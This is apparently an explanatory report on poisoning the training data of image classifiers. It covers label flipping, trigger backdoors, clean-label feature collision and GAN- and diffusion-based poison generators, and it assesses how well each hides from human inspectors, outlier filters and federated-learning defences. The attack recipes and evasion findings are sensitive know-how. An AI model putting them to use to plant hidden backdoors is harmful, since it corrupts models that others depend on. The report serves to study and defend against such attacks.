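# Visual concealment of poisoned training images: what the eye, the label and software can detect

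## Poisoned images, classes and labels

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training samples so that the trained model misbehaves. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are a much-studied target, and the pictures that poison them often look ordinary. Researchers who propose a new attack commonly print a few poisoned pictures next to clean ones and take the likeness as a sign that the attack is stealthy. But a classifier also learns from each picture's label, which these comparisons may leave out.

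### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes in an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. It learns to tell classes apart, such as dogs and cats, from examples rather than hand-written rules. Each example, called a training sample, is an image paired with a label that names a class.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, describe training as a search for the value of $\theta$ that makes this average as small as possible:

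$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(x_1, y_1, \theta) + \dots + \mathcal{L}(x_n, y_n, \theta)}{n}$$

Here $x_1$ is the first image and $y_1$ is its label, and so on through all $n$ pairs. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model does on one pair, and is typically large when the model gives the label a low probability. Training changes $\theta$ in many small steps, each meant to reduce the average loss over all $n$ pairs.

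The loss formula includes the image and its label, but has no term for what the image really shows. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", the model lowers its loss by learning to answer "cat". Turner and colleagues add that the usual training procedure gives more weight to samples the model handles badly. Mislabelled pictures tend to be among these, which helps explain how a few bad samples can do a lot of damage.

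### How poison gets into a training set

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the term data poisoning when an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. An attacker can gain this control cheaply because many large image sets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. If a web domain lapses, whoever buys it can serve any picture from the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked ten such datasets and found that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the set. For LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned pictures, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or about 40,000 pictures.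 An attacker may not need to buy anything. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker can leave poisoned pictures online and wait for a data-collecting program to pick them up.

Poisoning can also come from outside suppliers, since a company may buy its data from a vendor or outsource training entirely. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied a dishonest training contractor who can add samples with any label, change the training settings, and return a model that passes the customer's accuracy check.

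Dishonest participants are a danger in federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays with its owners. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) describes how a round of training works. A central server sends the current model to the participants and selects some of them to train it on their own data and send back the updated parameters. The server then averages these updates into a new shared model for the next round. Hospitals or factories can cooperate like this without showing each other their images. But because the server receives only parameters, nobody running it can look at a suspicious image or check its label.

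Vassilev and colleagues list documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory against Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, but none against an image classifier. Almost all that researchers know about poisoned images comes from experiments in which they carry out the attacks themselves.

### What the attacker changes

An attacker can change the label, the image, or both. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks this way, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division under other names.

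Song and Yan's *NEU surface defect database* contains 1,800 greyscale pictures of hot-rolled steel strip, 300 for each of six kinds of defect. The six include scratches, which are marks of abrasion, and pitted surface, which *Deep Metallic Surface Defect Detection* describes as corrosion that is small in diameter but deep. Suppose an attacker wants a model trained on these pictures to report scratches as pitting. Scratches are then the source class, which the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and pitted surface is the target class, which the attacker wants it to report instead.

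**Label only.** The attacker takes a genuine picture of a scratch and changes its label to "pitted surface" without altering any pixels. This is called label flipping, and it requires no knowledge of the model. Tolpegin and colleagues tested it in federated learning with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. In one experiment, five of the 50 participants were dishonest and relabelled all their airplanes as birds. The share of airplanes that the shared model recognised fell by 6.28 percentage points, while the combined change across the eight classes not involved was 0.34 points. This kind of damage is hard to see in overall accuracy because airplanes are only a tenth of the test pictures. In a harsher run, 40% of the participants were dishonest and relabelled dogs as cats. The model stopped recognising dogs entirely, and its overall accuracy fell from 78.3%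 to 74.4%.

An attacker can alter only the image, starting with a correctly labeled picture of pitting and changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The changes make the network's internal representation of the picture resemble that of a particular scratch. A model trained to label this picture "pitted surface" may then give the scratch the same label. Shafahi and colleagues built attacks of this type with pictures of animals and airplanes.

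Their vocabulary can confuse a reader who is used to label flipping. They call the class that the poison looks like the "base class" and the picture that the attacker wants misclassified the "target". In the steel example, their base class would be pitted surface and their target would be the scratch. Here, source class means the class whose appearance the poisoned image has, which in label flipping is also the class under attack. In an image-only attack like this one, the poisoned picture shows pitting, so pitting is both the source class and the target class, and the victim is a scratch that never appears in the training set.

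An attacker can change **both the image and the label**, for example by adding a small square to one corner of a picture of a scratch and relabeling it "pitted surface". After training on enough such samples, the model learns a backdoor, a rule that produces the attacker's answer whenever the mark, called the trigger, is present. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea with a classifier of US traffic signs that classified a stop sign as a speed limit when it had a sticker on it. Their backdoors reduced accuracy on unmarked signs by less than 1%, so an owner who runs the usual test on clean pictures learns almost nothing about whether the model has a backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time in every condition, and accuracy on clean handwritten digits never changed by more than 1.2 percentage points.

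A standard backdoor relies heavily on the changed label. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger only on pictures that already belonged to the target class, the attack was ineffective, because the model could classify those pictures from their ordinary content without learning the trigger.

An attacker can also make the image from scratch. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) train an image generator to produce pictures that look like the source class and are paired with the target label.

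### Two meanings of "looks like its source class"

A poisoned image that looks like its source class may have the wrong label or the right one. Mislabelled poison, which much of the literature calls dirty-label, shows class A but has the label B, such as a scratch labelled "pitted surface". Clean-label poison shows class A and has the label A, but an alteration hidden in its pixels will cause trouble later. An example is an altered picture of pitting that is correctly labelled.

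Without their labels, the two pictures may look equally harmless. Only the mislabelled one conflicts with its label, so an inspector who sees the label may catch it. *Checkerboard* (2026) says dirty-label attacks are generally less stealthy because of this mismatch, and the people Zeng and colleagues tested were much better at spotting poisoned images with changed labels than those with unchanged labels.

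The inspector has to know the classes to recognize a wrong label. Song and Yan note that scratches may run in any direction, and that rolled-in scale (mill scale pressed into the steel during rolling), crazing (a pattern of cracks) and pitted surface resemble one another. If an attacker labels an image of crazing as "pitted surface", the label contradicts the image, but a layman could see nothing wrong.

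Authors differ on how to distinguish clean-label from mislabelled poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack clean-label when the attacker has no control over the labels, while Turner and colleagues ask whether the samples appear correctly labelled to a human. These tests usually agree, but they can differ when an attacker buys a lapsed web domain. Carlini and colleagues explain that the buyer can replace the image but not the caption, which is stored in the published list. If the new image has nothing to do with the caption, the attack is clean-label by the first test, but the sample is mislabelled by the second. For someone inspecting data, it matters whether the image and label match, regardless of who caused a mismatch, so this report uses "mislabelled" and "clean-label" in that sense from here on.

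### Measuring the poison and its effect

The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. For an attack from one source class to one target class, Liu and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{s \to t}}{N_{\text{source}}}$$

where $N_{\text{source}}$ is the number of test images from the source class and $N_{s \to t}$ the number of those that the model assigns to the target class. For a backdoor, the tester first adds the trigger to the test images. Turner and colleagues then count images from every class except the target class, so their figure covers more ground than a figure for a single source class.

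Neither version has a baseline of zero, because a model trained on clean data also makes mistakes, and some of them happen to be the ones the attacker wants. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that models trained on clean labels classified 0.1% of trucks carrying the trigger as deer, but 6.1% of dogs carrying it as cats. An attack success rate of 10% would therefore be far above the baseline for trucks and deer, but not for dogs and cats.

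The poison rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) writes it as $M/N$, with $M$ poisoned samples in a set of $N$. The running example will be a set of 1,000 images in ten classes, with 100 of the images poisoned, which gives a poison rate of 10%. An inspector who picked 100 images at random would find about ten poisoned ones on average, and any real method of inspection has to beat that. The poisoned images may be mislabelled or clean-label, and the inspector may see the images with or without their labels.

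The running example resembles a real experiment, in which Tolpegin and colleagues divided the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 at random among 50 participants. Each participant got 1,000 pictures, about 100 per class, so a dishonest one who relabels a whole class ends up with almost exactly the set just described. Five such participants would poison only about 500 of the federation's 50,000 pictures, a rate of 1%, so a poison rate means little unless one knows which set it refers to. The running example's 10% is also far higher than the rate somebody could achieve in a web-scale collection by spending $60 on lapsed domains, so an inspector of scraped data would have to search for much longer.

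Liu and colleagues write that even experienced observers find it hard to tell their generated poisons from real pictures by eye, "without access to label information". That is a major condition, because their attack deliberately gives each of these pictures a wrong label. It leaves open why poisoned images look right, what it proves when they do, and how much more an inspector can find by checking the label too.

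## How a generator makes poisoned images that look like the source class

The poisoned images in Liu and colleagues' attack look like the source class because the attacker trains an image generator to imitate source-class photographs. The generator is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), and the attack changes one thing about how GANs are usually trained.

### Generative adversarial networks

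A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$, called noise, into an image. The discriminator, $D$, takes in a real or generated image and estimates the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts the discriminator so that it scores real images higher and generated images lower. The next step adjusts the generator so that the discriminator scores its images higher.

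*Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) gives the standard objective:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, the first over real images and the second over noise. The discriminator's training steps raise $V$, which is largest when real images score close to 1 and generated images score close to 0. The generator's training steps lower $V$. Since the generator does not affect the first average, it can lower $V$ only by producing images that the discriminator scores highly.

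The formula never compares a generated image with a particular photograph, so the resemblance has to come through the discriminator. Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the frequency of an image $x$ among real images and $p_g(x)$ its frequency among generated ones. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

An image that is three times as common among the real images as among the generated ones scores 0.75. The generator gains by producing more images of that kind, until none are rarer among the generated images than among the real ones. At that point $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, every image scores 0.5, and the discriminator does no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs in 2014, proved that the game reaches its optimum at exactly this point. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds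 that learning in this game resembles minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that real neural networks don't meet the usual conditions for reaching this optimum. One common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing a narrow range of images instead of the full variety in the data.

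Practitioners also change the generator's half of the objective. Early in training its images are so poor that they all score close to 0, and there $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat, so it gives the generator very little direction. They therefore have the generator minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log D(G(z))]$$

which is steep where the other expression is flat. Both versions reward the generator for images that score highly.

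### Drawing a picture for a given label

An ordinary GAN offers no control over which class it draws. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) solved this by feeding a label $y$ into both networks:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\log D(x \mid y)] + \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid y) \mid y))]$$

In this formula from *Image Generation Models* (2026), the first average runs over pairs of an image and its label. The discriminator still raises $V$ and the generator still lowers it, but each score now applies to a pair. A flawless picture of a scratch should score close to 0 if its label is "pitted surface", because correctly labeled training data contains no such pair.

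The earlier argument about the optimum holds for each label separately. At the optimum, the generator's output for a label has the same distribution as the training images with that label. Both networks learn what a label means only from these pairs of images and labels. The label "pitted surface" is therefore an arbitrary code, and whoever controls the pairs decides what it stands for.

### How PoiCGAN flips the label

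Liu and colleagues' attack, PoiCGAN, uses exactly this. The attacker controls some of the participants in a federated system for classifying industrial images, and with them a supply of real, correctly labelled pictures. Suppose again that the aim is to make the shared model report scratches as pitting. The attacker changes the label of every real scratch to "pitted surface" and leaves all other labels alone. The generator receives noise together with the label "pitted surface" and draws some pictures. The discriminator then trains on three kinds of pairs:

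| Picture | Label | Training treats the pair as |
|---|---|---|
| Real scratch | Pitted surface | Genuine |
| Real picture of another class | Its own class | Genuine |
| Generated picture | Pitted surface | Generated |

Only the first row departs from an ordinary conditional GAN. In symbols, with $s$ for the source class and $t$ for the target label, the discriminator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_i \mid y_i)] - \mathbb{E}[\log D(x_s \mid t)] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid t) \mid t))], \quad i \neq s$$

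The attack is in the middle term, which raises the score of real scratches labelled "pitted surface". The next step updates the generator so that its pictures score higher under that label, and the cycle repeats. After training, the attacker uses the generator with the label "pitted surface" to produce pictures of scratches. The attacker gives these to the compromised participants, which train only on them.

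The resemblance follows from the objective. Leave aside for a moment the real pictures of pitting, which are among the "other classes". The only pictures that training treats as genuine under the target label are then scratches, so the best discriminator returns

$$D^*(x \mid t) = \frac{p_s(x)}{p_s(x) + p_g(x \mid t)}$$

where $p_s$ is the distribution of real scratches. By the same reasoning as before, the generator's optimum is $p_g(x \mid t) = p_s(x)$. If training went perfectly, the generated scratches would be as varied as real ones and statistically indistinguishable from them. The attacker needs no special device to deceive the eye and the objective contains no term for one. PoiCGAN is an ordinary conditional GAN trained on data with flipped labels, and its pictures look like scratches for the same reason that any good GAN's pictures look like its training data.

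Adding the real pictures of pitting back in changes the result slightly. Their own label is the target label, so the discriminator receives real pictures of both pitting and scratches labelled "pitted surface". The loss gives the relabelled scratches the same total weight as all the other classes together. With six equally common classes, as in the steel database, pitting makes up a fifth of those others, so the generator's ideal output would be five pictures of scratches for every one of pitting. Liu and colleagues say that the generator should produce only source-class images, but their loss function also rewards some pictures of pitting. Those pictures would be correctly labelled and would help the attacker little.

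PoiCGAN trains its discriminator, the network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, on pairs in which real scratches are labeled "pitted surface". If the discriminator ends up scoring the poisons at one half, they match real scratches, but it can't detect that the label is wrong. Its failure to tell the poisons from real images is therefore not evidence that other detectors would fail too. A discriminator trained on correctly labeled pairs would separate these poisons from genuine pitting almost perfectly wherever the two classes look different.

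One formula in the paper needs correcting. Liu and colleagues say that the generator should push the discriminator's score towards 1, but print its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid t) \mid t))]$$

and minimise it. For a generated picture that scores 0.99, this loss is about 4.6. For one that scores 0.01, it is about 0.01. Minimising it would therefore train the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator rejects. The same sign appears in their algorithm. The form they give earlier for ordinary conditional GANs, $-\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z \mid t))]$, has the right sign and matches their description. Their pictures do come to resemble the source class as training goes on, so the mistake is probably confined to the page.

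### Why longer training can weaken the attack

Liu and colleagues show generated pictures from four stages of training on three datasets: the steel defects, faults on power lines, and Kylberg, which contains textures of materials such as wood, stone and fabric. On all three, the pictures look steadily more like the source class as training continues. After the same amount of training, the power-line pictures are the best and the Kylberg textures the worst. They attribute this to the power-line photographs being more complex, which makes differences harder to see.

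They then used Kylberg to test how the generator's training length affects the attack. After too little training, its images had hardly any recognisable features of the source class, so a model trained on them learned no firm link between that class and the target label, and the attack success rate was low. These images also reduced the model's accuracy on its ordinary task. Attack success and accuracy both rose with more training. At the length the researchers chose, the attack success rate was 80% and overall accuracy was close to 90%, against 99.2% for a model that had not been attacked.

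Beyond that point the attack success rate fell. According to Liu and colleagues, the generated pictures had become so similar to real source-class pictures that the attack was in effect ordinary label flipping. Honest participants hold pictures of the same class with the correct label, which contradict the mislabeled near-copies. If the correctly labeled pictures influence the model more, attack success should fall while accuracy holds up, and accuracy did trend upward. But Liu and colleagues used only one dataset and did not test the explanation separately.

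Close copying would not be surprising, because the generator may have had very few pictures to learn from. Kylberg's 3,920 training pictures cover six classes, and the experiment had 20 participants. If the split was even, each participant held about 33 pictures of the source class.

The most realistic poisons were not the most effective. Label flipping also gives a perfect likeness without a generator, because it puts a false label on a real photograph from the source class. Likeness therefore cannot be the reason to prefer PoiCGAN to label flipping. Liu and colleagues also see another advantage in PoiCGAN, which is that the parameters of a model trained on its poisons stay closer to those of honest models.

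### pGAN: resemblance against damage

An older attack makes the generator serve two aims at once. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, added a third network to the usual two: a classifier that stands in for the model under attack. Their system, pGAN, solves

$$\min_G \max_{D,C} \; \alpha \, V(D,G) + (1-\alpha) \, W(C,G)$$

$V$ is the conditional GAN objective for the class that the poison's label names. $W$ is the negative of the classifier's average loss on a mixture of real and poisoned samples. Training the classifier raises $W$ by reducing its errors, while training the generator lowers $W$ by producing images that are hard to learn from. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between resemblance and damage to the classifier. The generator is trained only for damage at $\alpha = 0$ and only for resemblance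 at $\alpha = 1$, where pGAN is an ordinary conditional GAN.

The important difference between pGAN and PoiCGAN is which class the picture has to resemble. PoiCGAN draws scratches and labels them "pitted surface", so the picture doesn't match its label. In pGAN, the discriminator compares the poisons with genuine examples of the labelled class. To make a model classify 3s as 5s, pGAN produces pictures labelled "5" that should pass for 5s.

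Muñoz-González and colleagues first showed the effect of $\alpha$ on an artificial problem with two slightly overlapping clouds of points, one green and one blue. The poison, which was labelled green, covered the green cloud at $\alpha = 1$. At lower values it moved towards the overlap, where the classifier was weakest, and at $\alpha = 0.2$ most of it was still too close to genuine green points to be called an outlier. At $\alpha = 0$ it landed far from the overlap. The generator was therefore doing more than averaging the two classes, and the requirement to resemble green points kept the poison near the boundary between them.

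With real images, the boundary region contains hybrids of the two classes. Muñoz-González and colleagues used handwritten 3s and 5s from MNIST, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. At $\alpha = 0.3$, some of the poisoned digits were 5s with features of a 3. Others looked more like a 3 but shared most of their pixels with genuine 5s, differing only in the upper stroke. The poisoned footwear resembled high-top sneakers or low-cut ankle boots, and some of the genuine images were just as hard to classify.

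Such hybrids fall somewhere between mislabelled and clean-label poison. An inspector who sees a low-cut boot labelled "ankle boot" has little reason to object, and no fact about the picture determines which label is correct, because it isn't a photograph of a real shoe. This depends on the classes overlapping in appearance. A generator could make far fewer plausible hybrids of airplanes and frogs.

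Poisoned images that looked more like the source class did less damage. On the two-digit task, replacing genuine 5s with poison until it made up 40% of the training set raised the test error from 2.5% to more than 12% at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the error rose less at larger values of $\alpha$. The footwear task was harder to poison, although its error without an attack was higher, at 4.75%. The damage also shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 samples with the share of poison held at 20%.

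A narrower attack needed much less poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 samples of all ten digits and tried only to make it misclassify 3s as 5s. With 4% poison, the share of 3s classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error increased only slightly. But 4% is a large amount relative to a single class. It comes to 400 images, all labeled "5", in a set where a typical digit has about 1,000.

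To test whether software could remove the poison before training, the researchers built an outlier filter for each class from 500 trusted examples of that class. Each filter measured a picture's distance from its nearest neighbours among the trusted pictures of its labelled class and rejected the picture if that distance exceeded a threshold. On the digits, they tried two thresholds, which rejected an average of 5% and 10% of the genuine pictures. At every setting of $\alpha$ from 0.1 up, the filters rejected a smaller share of the poisoned pictures than of the genuine ones.

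In the running example of 100 poisoned images among 1,000, a filter like the stricter-seeming of these would reject 10% of the clean images, or 90, and a lower percentage of the poisoned ones, so fewer than ten. Poisoned images would make up a smaller share of the rejected images than of the whole set, so an inspector would do better to pick images at random.

Genuine handwriting includes odd specimens, which the filters reject. The generator learns to produce mostly typical pictures, so its output contains fewer oddities than the real data. Even at $\alpha = 0$, where resemblance was not required, the filters rejected few poisons. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that 3s and 5s are so alike that a picture resembling a 3 still lies close to genuine 5s.

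The researchers also compared pGAN with a restricted form of label flipping, which changed labels only on images close to the other class. When the same filters screened the training data, pGAN did more damage. It also raised only the type of error it targeted, whereas label flipping raised errors in both directions. The researchers expected unrestricted label flipping to do more damage than pGAN if nobody filtered the data.

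**Why the discriminator stays above chance.** An ordinary GAN can in theory drive its discriminator down to coin-tossing. pGAN cannot, except at $\alpha = 1$, because the pull towards damage keeps the distribution of the poison, $p_p$, different from that of the genuine pictures, $p_x$. Given equal numbers of both, the best possible discriminator classifies correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\int |p_x(x) - p_p(x)|\,dx$$

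which exceeds one half whenever the two distributions differ. A poison that harms the model by being unlike the real data must leave some statistical trace of the difference.

pGAN's discriminator beats chance, while the outlier filters do worse than chance. The filters measure only whether a picture is unusual, and a 5 with a slightly 3-like top stroke is not unusual, since real people write such 5s. These 5s are more common among the poisons than among the genuine pictures, and the discriminator can learn this difference because it trains on examples of both. An inspector who has never seen a confirmed poison lacks the examples needed to learn it.

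### PoisonGAN and VagueGAN

PoisonGAN, a 2020 attack on federated learning, generates extra images with a GAN whose discriminator the attacker builds from the shared model. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, describe PoisonGAN as data augmentation more than an attack in itself. The GAN produces fairly good extra images, and the harm comes from flipping their labels afterwards. These images look like their source class for the same reason as in PoiCGAN, which does the relabelling during training instead.

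Sun and colleagues' own attack, VagueGAN, goes the other way and makes bad pictures on purpose. It leaves the labels correct and generates vague, noisy versions of each class, which lower the shared model's accuracy across all classes. The noisier the pictures, the more damage they do and the further the poisoned models drift from honest ones. To control the vagueness, Sun and colleagues multiply the discriminator's output by $1+\kappa$ in the objective, where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. They derive the ideal output as

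$$p_g(x) = \frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}\,p_{\text{data}}(x)$$

which cannot be correct, because for $\kappa = 0.5$ the probabilities would add up to a third. Writing $D'$ for $(1+\kappa)D$ turns their objective back into the standard one, so its ideal solution is still $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$ for every $\kappa$. The vagueness in their pictures must come from training that falls short of the ideal, and they do in fact stop it early.

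What exposes VagueGAN is the sameness of its output. A malicious participant that keeps training on similar generated pictures sends the server updates that are unusually similar from round to round, and the defence in the same paper looks for exactly that. (An unrelated system, also called VagueGAN, attacks image generators. Faisal and Jhuma (2025), in *VagueGAN*, use it to plant hidden patterns that change what a generator produces.)

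### Diffusion models take over

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. Such a model learns to remove noise added to real images, then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group as VagueGAN, replaces the GAN with a diffusion model because its output varies more. The attack keeps the labels correct and adds a disturbance to the generation process so that the images harm a model trained on them.

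In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the updates from PCDM's malicious participants were spread about as widely as honest ones, while VagueGAN's formed a telltale tight cluster. Both attacks did about the same damage. With 30% of the participants malicious and the data evenly mixed, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, fell from 55.7% to 37.3% under PCDM and to 39.4% under VagueGAN. With 20% malicious, VagueGAN did slightly more harm. Sun and colleagues rate PCDM's stealth as high and VagueGAN's as medium, but these ratings cover only how well the attacks hide from a server that compares models, not from a person looking at the pictures.

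Other attacks poison the generator that a victim uses to enlarge a training set. In *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), a tampered diffusion model that is asked for one class generates an image of another, with a magenta patch in it. A user who labels images by the class they requested will therefore mislabel the poisoned ones without anyone altering any labels. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) considers flipped labels ineffective in this setting because the mismatch is obvious, and instead hides triggers in generated images that do show the requested class. *TEMPO-Diffusion* also includes a variant of this kind, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies the same problem.

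The method in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to pGAN in how it balances two goals. At each step of removing noise, a classifier guides the image towards the class named by its label, and a second influence guides it towards images that would serve the attack. Souri and colleagues make the second influence much weaker so that the image stays in its class. Some of the resulting images pick up the colours of the picture that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, but still match their labels.

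With 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10's training set (0.1% of the total), the attack succeeded 70% of the time. *Witches' Brew*, an earlier method that starts from randomly chosen photographs, succeeded 20% of the time with the same number of poisoned images.

Souri and colleagues also had human annotators sort 500 of the generated images and 500 real ones into the ten classes without knowing which were which. The annotators chose the intended class for 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the real ones, which is good evidence that the generated images match their labels. Nobody asked the annotators to pick out the generated images, so the results are weak evidence of whether people could. The annotators also saw the generated images before the attackers made the small pixel changes that complete the poison.

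## How small alterations hide poison in correctly labelled images

An attacker can make clean-label poison without a generator by slightly changing the pixels of a real, correctly labelled photograph. A person still sees the same innocent picture, but the changes can make a network treat it very differently.

### Pixels and features

A colour picture is a list of numbers, three per pixel, usually from 0 to 255. Attackers keep their alterations small by setting a perturbation limit, $\varepsilon$. The most common limit, $\ell_\infty$, applies to each number separately. With a limit of 8/255, no number may change by more than 8, about 3% of the range. An $\ell_2$ limit instead caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes in a few places if the rest of the picture stays nearly the same.

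A classifier processes these numbers in layers. Shafahi and colleagues use the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the picture's features. The network in their main experiment has 2,048 of them. The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features, so two pictures with nearly the same features get nearly the same scores, however different their pixels are. The features can be treated as coordinates in a feature space, where pictures of one class tend to lie close together.

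Small changes to an image's pixels can add up to a large move in feature space. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, where every weight has size $w* but some are negative. If each value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and the feature typically changes by about $\varepsilon w\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the values with positive weights and lower the others, so that the feature changes by $\varepsilon w n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's change moves the feature about 388 times as far as random noise of the same strength.

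Real features are more complicated than weighted sums, but they behave roughly like them for small changes. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues built a poisoning attack on this in 2018. The attacker chooses a victim, $t$, which is a test image that the model should misclassify, and a base image, $b$, from the class that the model should report instead. In the steel example, $t$ is a scratch and $b$ is a picture of pitting. The poisoned picture is

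$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the features of $x$.

The first term is the squared distance between the picture and the scratch in feature space. Minimising it alone could produce any picture with the right features, including the scratch itself. The second term, the squared pixel distance from the picture of pitting, keeps the result looking like pitting. It is weighted by $\beta$, and a very large $\beta$ leaves the base image almost unchanged and harmless, while a very small one allows obvious noise. The method starts from $b$ and alternates between moving the features closer to the scratch's and moving the pixels part of the way back. The remaining changes affect the features a lot but the pixels only a little.

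A model trained on clean data would classify $p$ as a scratch. But $p$ carries the label "pitted surface", so training shifts the boundary between the classes until $p$ falls on the pitting side. The real scratch lies next to $p$ in feature space, so it ends up on that side too. That scratch isn't in the training set, so no training sample moves the boundary back.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this with transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network that somebody else has trained, freezes most of its layers and trains the rest. They trained only the last layer, to tell dogs from fish. In each of 1,099 runs, they added one poisoned photograph to about 1,800 clean ones and tried to make the model misclassify a different test image. Every run succeeded, and the model's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on the other test images fell by only 0.2% on average.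 The attack still succeeded every time when they replaced the pixel penalty with a limit of 2/255.

These conditions favoured the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

A single poison image failed when all the network's layers were trained. The image was a picture of a frog, altered so that its features matched an airplane's. Training on it barely moved the boundary between the classes. Instead, the earlier layers changed until the altered frog's features were back among those of other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were. The attack exploits a flaw in how the network computes features, and training on the poison corrects that flaw.

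To get around this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the victim into each base image before altering it. With the copy at 30% opacity, 50 poisons made from different base images caused a bird to be classified as a dog about 60% of the time. In CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, they judged the copy often hard to recognise at 30% opacity but noticeable at 50%.

### Label-consistent backdoors, hidden triggers and gradient matching

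Feature collision makes the model misclassify one chosen image. A backdoor has to work on any image that carries the trigger, and a model normally ignores a trigger on correctly labelled pictures, whose ordinary content is enough. Turner and colleagues solved this in 2019 by making the ordinary content less useful. Before adding the trigger, they replaced each picture $x$ with

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

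The attacker alters each picture, within the limit, so that a separate, already trained classifier does as badly as possible on it. The label $y$ stays correct. The content of such pictures is hard for a model to use in training, so the trigger becomes the easiest clue to the label.

Turner and colleagues set an $\ell_2$ limit of 300 on the alteration for CIFAR-10, or about 5 levels per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. With 75 poisoned pictures, or 1.5% of the target class, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes. Without the alteration, the attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 pictures. They also checked that the model relied on the trigger. During training, its loss was low on the poisoned pictures but stayed high on the same pictures without the trigger.

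They also tried using a GAN to move each picture a fifth of the way towards another class. This worked less well, possibly because the blended pictures were blurry. A model can learn to use the trigger when a picture has no clear features and still ignore it in a sharp photograph.

Label-consistent backdoors leave the trigger in the training pictures, where an inspector could find it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept it out of them. Their poison solves

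$$\min_z \|f(z) - f(\tilde{v})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - b\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is a picture from the target class, and $\tilde{v}$ is a picture from the attacked class with a small coloured patch, the trigger, pasted on it. The formula is close to that of feature collision, but replaces the pixel penalty with a fixed limit of 16/255. The method uses many pictures and patch positions so that the backdoor also works on new images.

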